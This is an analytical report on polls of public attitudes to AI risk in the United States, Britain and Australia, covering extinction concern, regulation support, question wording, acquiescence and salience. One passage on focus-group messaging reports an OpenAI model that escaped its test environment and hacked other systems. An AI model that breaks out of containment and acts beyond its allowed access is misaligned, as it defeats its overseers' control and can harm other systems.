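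In the first half of September 2026, people in the AI industry issued a series of public warnings about the dangers of AI. YouGov asked Britons on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to several warnings in a single week. On 16 September, the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported an American poll "in the wake of" the warnings.

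The warnings may have added to concern, but they cannot have started the rise, because Pew and the ONS finished their latest surveys in June and YouGov's American figure had recovered more than a year earlier. The increase among American liberals is harder to date, because the comparison is between 2023 and September 2026, and anything in between could have contributed. Conservatives could hear the same warnings, yet their concern was no higher than in 2023. If the warnings did change minds in America, they probably changed far more among liberals than among conservatives.

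A better test would require asking the same question in late August and late September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival at the end of the month, but a single poll taken after an event cannot show what the event changed.

### Where the three countries agree and differ

In all three countries, people who expect more harm than good from AI now clearly outnumber those who expect more good than harm. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) places Britain with the United States and Australia in a group of anxious English-speaking countries. In Britain, 62% said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across all 32 countries surveyed.

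The share of people who say AI's risks outweigh its benefits has also risen at nearly the same rate in Australia and Britain, by 12 points in the Lowy poll and 13 in the ONS survey over about two years. The share is much higher in Australia (64%, compared with 38% in Britain), mainly because Britons could answer that risks and benefits were equal. Among people who chose either risks or benefits, 65% of Australians and 75% of Britons chose risks.

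The American rise seems to have come earlier, between 2022 and 2023. This difference may partly reflect when pollsters began asking, since the Lowy and ONS series both start after ChatGPT's first year. The 10-point jump on YouGov's British question in 2023 suggests that Britain also had an early rise.

Fear of extinction from AI rose by 5 points in Australia between August 2023 and October 2025. In the United States, it fell and then recovered to near its starting level over roughly the same period. Young people have become more negative about AI in both countries. In Britain, the ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits.

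The United States stands out most clearly for its political split. American liberals and conservatives now differ by 17 points in their concern about extinction, whereas the British left and right support AI regulation about equally. Support for regulation is not the same as concern, so British voters could still be divided over how dangerous AI is. But a British government that wanted stricter rules would have less reason to expect opposition from one half of the electorate.

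## How wording changes answers on regulation and human extinction

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found majorities both for and against banning more powerful AI, among the same people on the same day. The institute also argues for government oversight of AI. Its *New Polling* (2026), for example, presented a survey of ten congressional districts with the message that voters "want lawmakers to act".

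### Support for regulation depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size, so the survey is about as precise as a random sample of 540 people.

Many of the questions were forced choices between two policies.

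| The choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

When the alternative included safeguards, support for banning data centres fell by 19 points and support for banning more powerful AI fell by 42 points, though the description of each ban stayed the same. People who rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would give these answers without contradicting themselves. The 63% shows that a ban is more popular than doing nothing, but not that most voters want one.

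SARA's finding of 86% support for a national regulator is similarly limited because the question covered only that proposal. It doesn't show whether Australians would prefer a new regulator to the government's plan at the time, which was to apply existing laws more strictly.

The Institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and concludes that majority support persists when the wording changes. But the questions differed in policy as well as wording. For example, 71% supported a bill requiring companies to test their systems before release, while 59% supported letting government experts test them. Both questions gave arguments for and against, including slower development. The gap was 16 points among Democrats and 7 among Republicans, so some Democrats may have been reacting to the Trump administration doing the testing.

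The AI Policy Institute says its forced-choice questions set each option against the strongest objection to it. The full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) supports this for some questions, but not for the one that produced the 78%. In that question, the safety-standards option mentioned stopping bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but no costs. The Institute also refers to split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample see different wordings, but the toplines don't mark any question as part of one. The differences between the eight results are therefore weak evidence of how wording alone affects answers.

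### Statements that are easy to agree with

Support was highest, at 82% to 86%, for three statements that voters could agree or disagree with, including one that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The agree-or-disagree format encourages acquiescence, since people may agree out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought than finding an objection.

Roy Morgan's use of opposite statements also makes it possible to measure acquiescence. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with anything, and a share *p* of the rest hold the view. Then *a* + (1 − *a*)*p* will agree with the statement, and *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) will agree with its opposite. These add up to 1 + *a*, so the excess over 100% is the share of people who agree with anything.

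The Institute published only one version of each statement, but the same formula shows how much acquiescence could matter. In its survey, 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. If 10% of voters would agree with anything, 82% of the others hold this view. If 30% would, the figure is still 77%. Acquiescence probably inflated the result slightly but is unlikely to have created the majority.

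The statement's content is a bigger problem because it combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" with the claim that Congress should deal with it. Voters who doubted the risk could not say so separately. The off-switch statement had a different weakness, which was that it gave no reason to disagree.

### Whether the sponsor matters

Pollsters that don't campaign on AI have found similar majorities. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In December 2025 Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters preferred developing AI carefully over moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 found that 86% favoured independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

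The Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 with identical wording, and says the results were close. This is useful evidence that the Institute's panels were sound, but the comparison can't detect bias in the questions, because YouGov asked the same ones.

A sponsor's influence is easier to see in the costs and alternatives that a survey includes. In September 2026, the research company Public First asked Americans about a more specific cost than slower development. If making AI safer meant that the United States fell behind other countries, 43% would accept that, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports these figures. The 43% is half the 86% who would accept a slowdown, but safety standards and national leadership are different enough that the cost may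 not explain the whole gap.

The number of options also matters. Public First offered a choice between pausing and continuing AI development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac gave people four options later that month, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who pick a pause from two options may prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it.

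### Concern, possibility and likelihood

Questions about extinction vary even more. Public First's poll for the news organisation Politico reached 2,064 adults, according to The Express Tribune. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the American magazine The Argument. The table lists both with other American polls, using the published wording.

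| Poll | What people judged | Answer scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | Concern | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | Likelihood, in words | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Percentage chance | Median of 15% |
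| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likelihood, in words | 27% likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity" | Size of the risk | 78% see some risk |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Concern | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The highest figures come from questions about what AI *could* do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can still agree that AI could destroy humanity. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a parent can be very concerned about a rare disease while expecting their child never to catch it.

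Quinnipiac's question was also broader than YouGov's, because something can threaten human survival without ending the human race. In September 2026, YouGov's figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. YouGov's national figure could have matched Quinnipiac's 73% only if moderates were far more worried than either group, so wording probably explains much of the difference.

The answers to one question in the Politico poll could support several headlines. 17% thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, 26% called it moderate, 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. A journalist could accurately report that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans see a risk, depending on which answers they counted. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used the 63%. But the question measured how large people thought the risk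 was, and someone who calls a risk "moderate" may not be terrified.

Even polls that ask about likelihood can disagree. A Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025 found that 53% considered such an outcome likely, about twice the share in The Argument's survey eight months later. Other measures of concern rose between 2025 and 2026, so this one is unlikely to have halved. One poll covered all adults and the other registered voters, but differences in the questions and answer options probably mattered more.

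Adding a time limit to the question should lower the figure. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 0.5% chance of wiping out humanity each year. The chance over *n* years is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 10% over 20 years, 22% over 50 and 63% over 200. That person could call extinction unlikely in the next two decades but likely in the long run.

Two Australian results fit this pattern. In August 2023, 20% of respondents told Roy Morgan that AI presents a risk of extinction within two decades. A few months later, about a third of SARA's respondents thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years. Roy Morgan's claim was weaker because it included even a small risk, yet fewer people accepted it. The shorter period is a likely reason, though Roy Morgan also allowed only yes-or-no answers.

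### Why one average misleads

Percentage answers are hard to summarise, though they seem to avoid vague words like "likely". In June 2023, Elsey and Moss estimated that Americans' most common answer for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was 15% and the mean was 26%.

Ten imaginary people would produce the same three figures if they answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 10%, 20%, 27%, 50%, 60% and 90%. The most common answer is 1%, and the median is 15%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The total is 260, so the mean is 26%. If the most worried person lowered their answer from 90% to 50%, the mean would drop to 22%, but the most common answer and the median would stay the same.

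A headline could accurately say that Americans' average estimate of the chance of extinction is one in four, or that their most common estimate is one in a hundred. Elsey and Moss recommend publishing the whole distribution rather than a single figure. They also caution that people may not fully grasp what their percentages imply. For example, some who answer 50% may just mean that they have no idea.

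The answer scale also affects the results. In April 2023, when the answers were in words, 66% of Americans said extinction was "not at all likely". In June, when the answers were numerical, only 13% put the chance at exactly zero. The June question covered a longer period, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Many people probably use "not at all likely" for anything below a few per cent.

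### How much people think about AI risk

A person can consider extinction likely and still give it little thought unless asked. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's survey named AI as one of their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two.

Only about 2% of respondents both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. That is roughly 7% of the 27% who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made little difference to people's political priorities.

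Earlier American results were similar. In June 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement, but Elsey and Moss found that 68% worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Concern has risen since 2024, so these figures may no longer describe Americans well.

Polls can also measure salience by asking about extinction without mentioning AI. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in summer 2024 to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. AI came up in 9% of responses, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov included AI in a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% picked it. People chose fewer causes from YouGov's list, which should have lowered AI's share, so the effect of the prompt may be larger than 8 points.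 Rethink Priorities suggests that AI may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that they may worry it sounds silly.

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans almost the same question since 2022. The share who named AI as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in its latest survey. With 300 people per survey, the margin of error on the last change is about 7 points, so the 10-point rise is probably real. The author warns against reading much into the 34% itself, because some participants did not take the questions seriously. The trend still suggests that AI now comes to mind for far more people as a cause of extinction, even if few of them treat it as a voting issue.

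### Whether these are real opinions

Some critics argue that most answers about extinction from AI are pseudo-opinions, which people make up on the spot about something they had not considered. Such answers would be easy to change and would have little effect on how people vote. The low salience of AI fits this view.

In 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology", rather than AI, would end the human race. It found that 41% were concerned, close to the 43% for AI in June 2025. But nuclear weapons are also a technology, and Americans rank nuclear war well above AI as a cause of extinction. If people had carefully considered every technology, clearly more of them should have been concerned in response to the broader question. Many seem to have answered from a general unease, or from whatever example came to mind.

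Even if everyone answered at random, the national percentage would barely change from one poll to the next, so stable results do not show that people hold real opinions. To test that, a pollster would need to question the same people twice and see whether they repeated their answers. But random answers could not explain why concern rose among liberals and not among conservatives, so at least some people's answers reflect something they have heard or believe.

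Answers can also differ because people interpret the question differently. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that 50% of 500 Americans surveyed in October 2025 agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An automated interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of. Among those who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The survey did not randomly assign people to think about society, so those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to do so.

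One reader of SARA's 2024 results worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt, because their answers looked suspiciously like those of specialists in existential risk. One of the researchers replied that the results were not so surprising, since members of the public had also given a fairly high chance of extinction from AI, about 5%, in an earlier forecasting tournament. The researcher added that most people are poor at distinguishing probabilities between 0.001% and 10%.

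The reply shows that SARA is not an outlier, but it doesn't answer the objection. The tournament's questions were also directly about extinction, so they could have prompted the same concern. The British results suggest that naming AI leads more people to choose it. But SARA named all 14 of its harms, and bias and surveillance still came last, an order that prompting alone would not produce. SARA's percentages may therefore overstate how much Australians worried about catastrophe before the survey, while still showing fairly well which dangers they took most seriously once they considered them.

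### Concrete harms or extinction

People who want stricter rules disagree about whether to talk about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that appealing directly to existential risk may not work to mobilise the public. It finds little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings increased public interest in regulation, and says people react badly to hearing about extinction.

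Some polls suggest that people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Clearer Thinking asked about 16 concerns and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the rest. Experience with AI may also affect people's views. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, which it describes as the two most exposed to AI.

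A case for regulation can still mention extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August, in which people recorded their reactions as they heard different messages. The most effective case for safeguards began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. This worked with both conservatives and liberals, but focus groups are small, and a good reaction may not last or lead anyone to act.

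A randomised experiment would give stronger evidence, but published ones on how people talk about AI risk seem to be rare. YouGov's 2023 test of the pause question was one, though it was too small to detect modest effects. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a more sensitive design. Participants give their views before and after reading a set of articles, so the researchers can measure how far each person's views move. Some sets describe AI in human terms, some do not, and a separate "Doomsday" set emphasises severe risks to society. Adding a set about jobs, scams and privacy would allow a direct comparison between concrete harms and catastrophe. Researchers would also need to record whether participants later acted, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician, to learn which message mobilises people.
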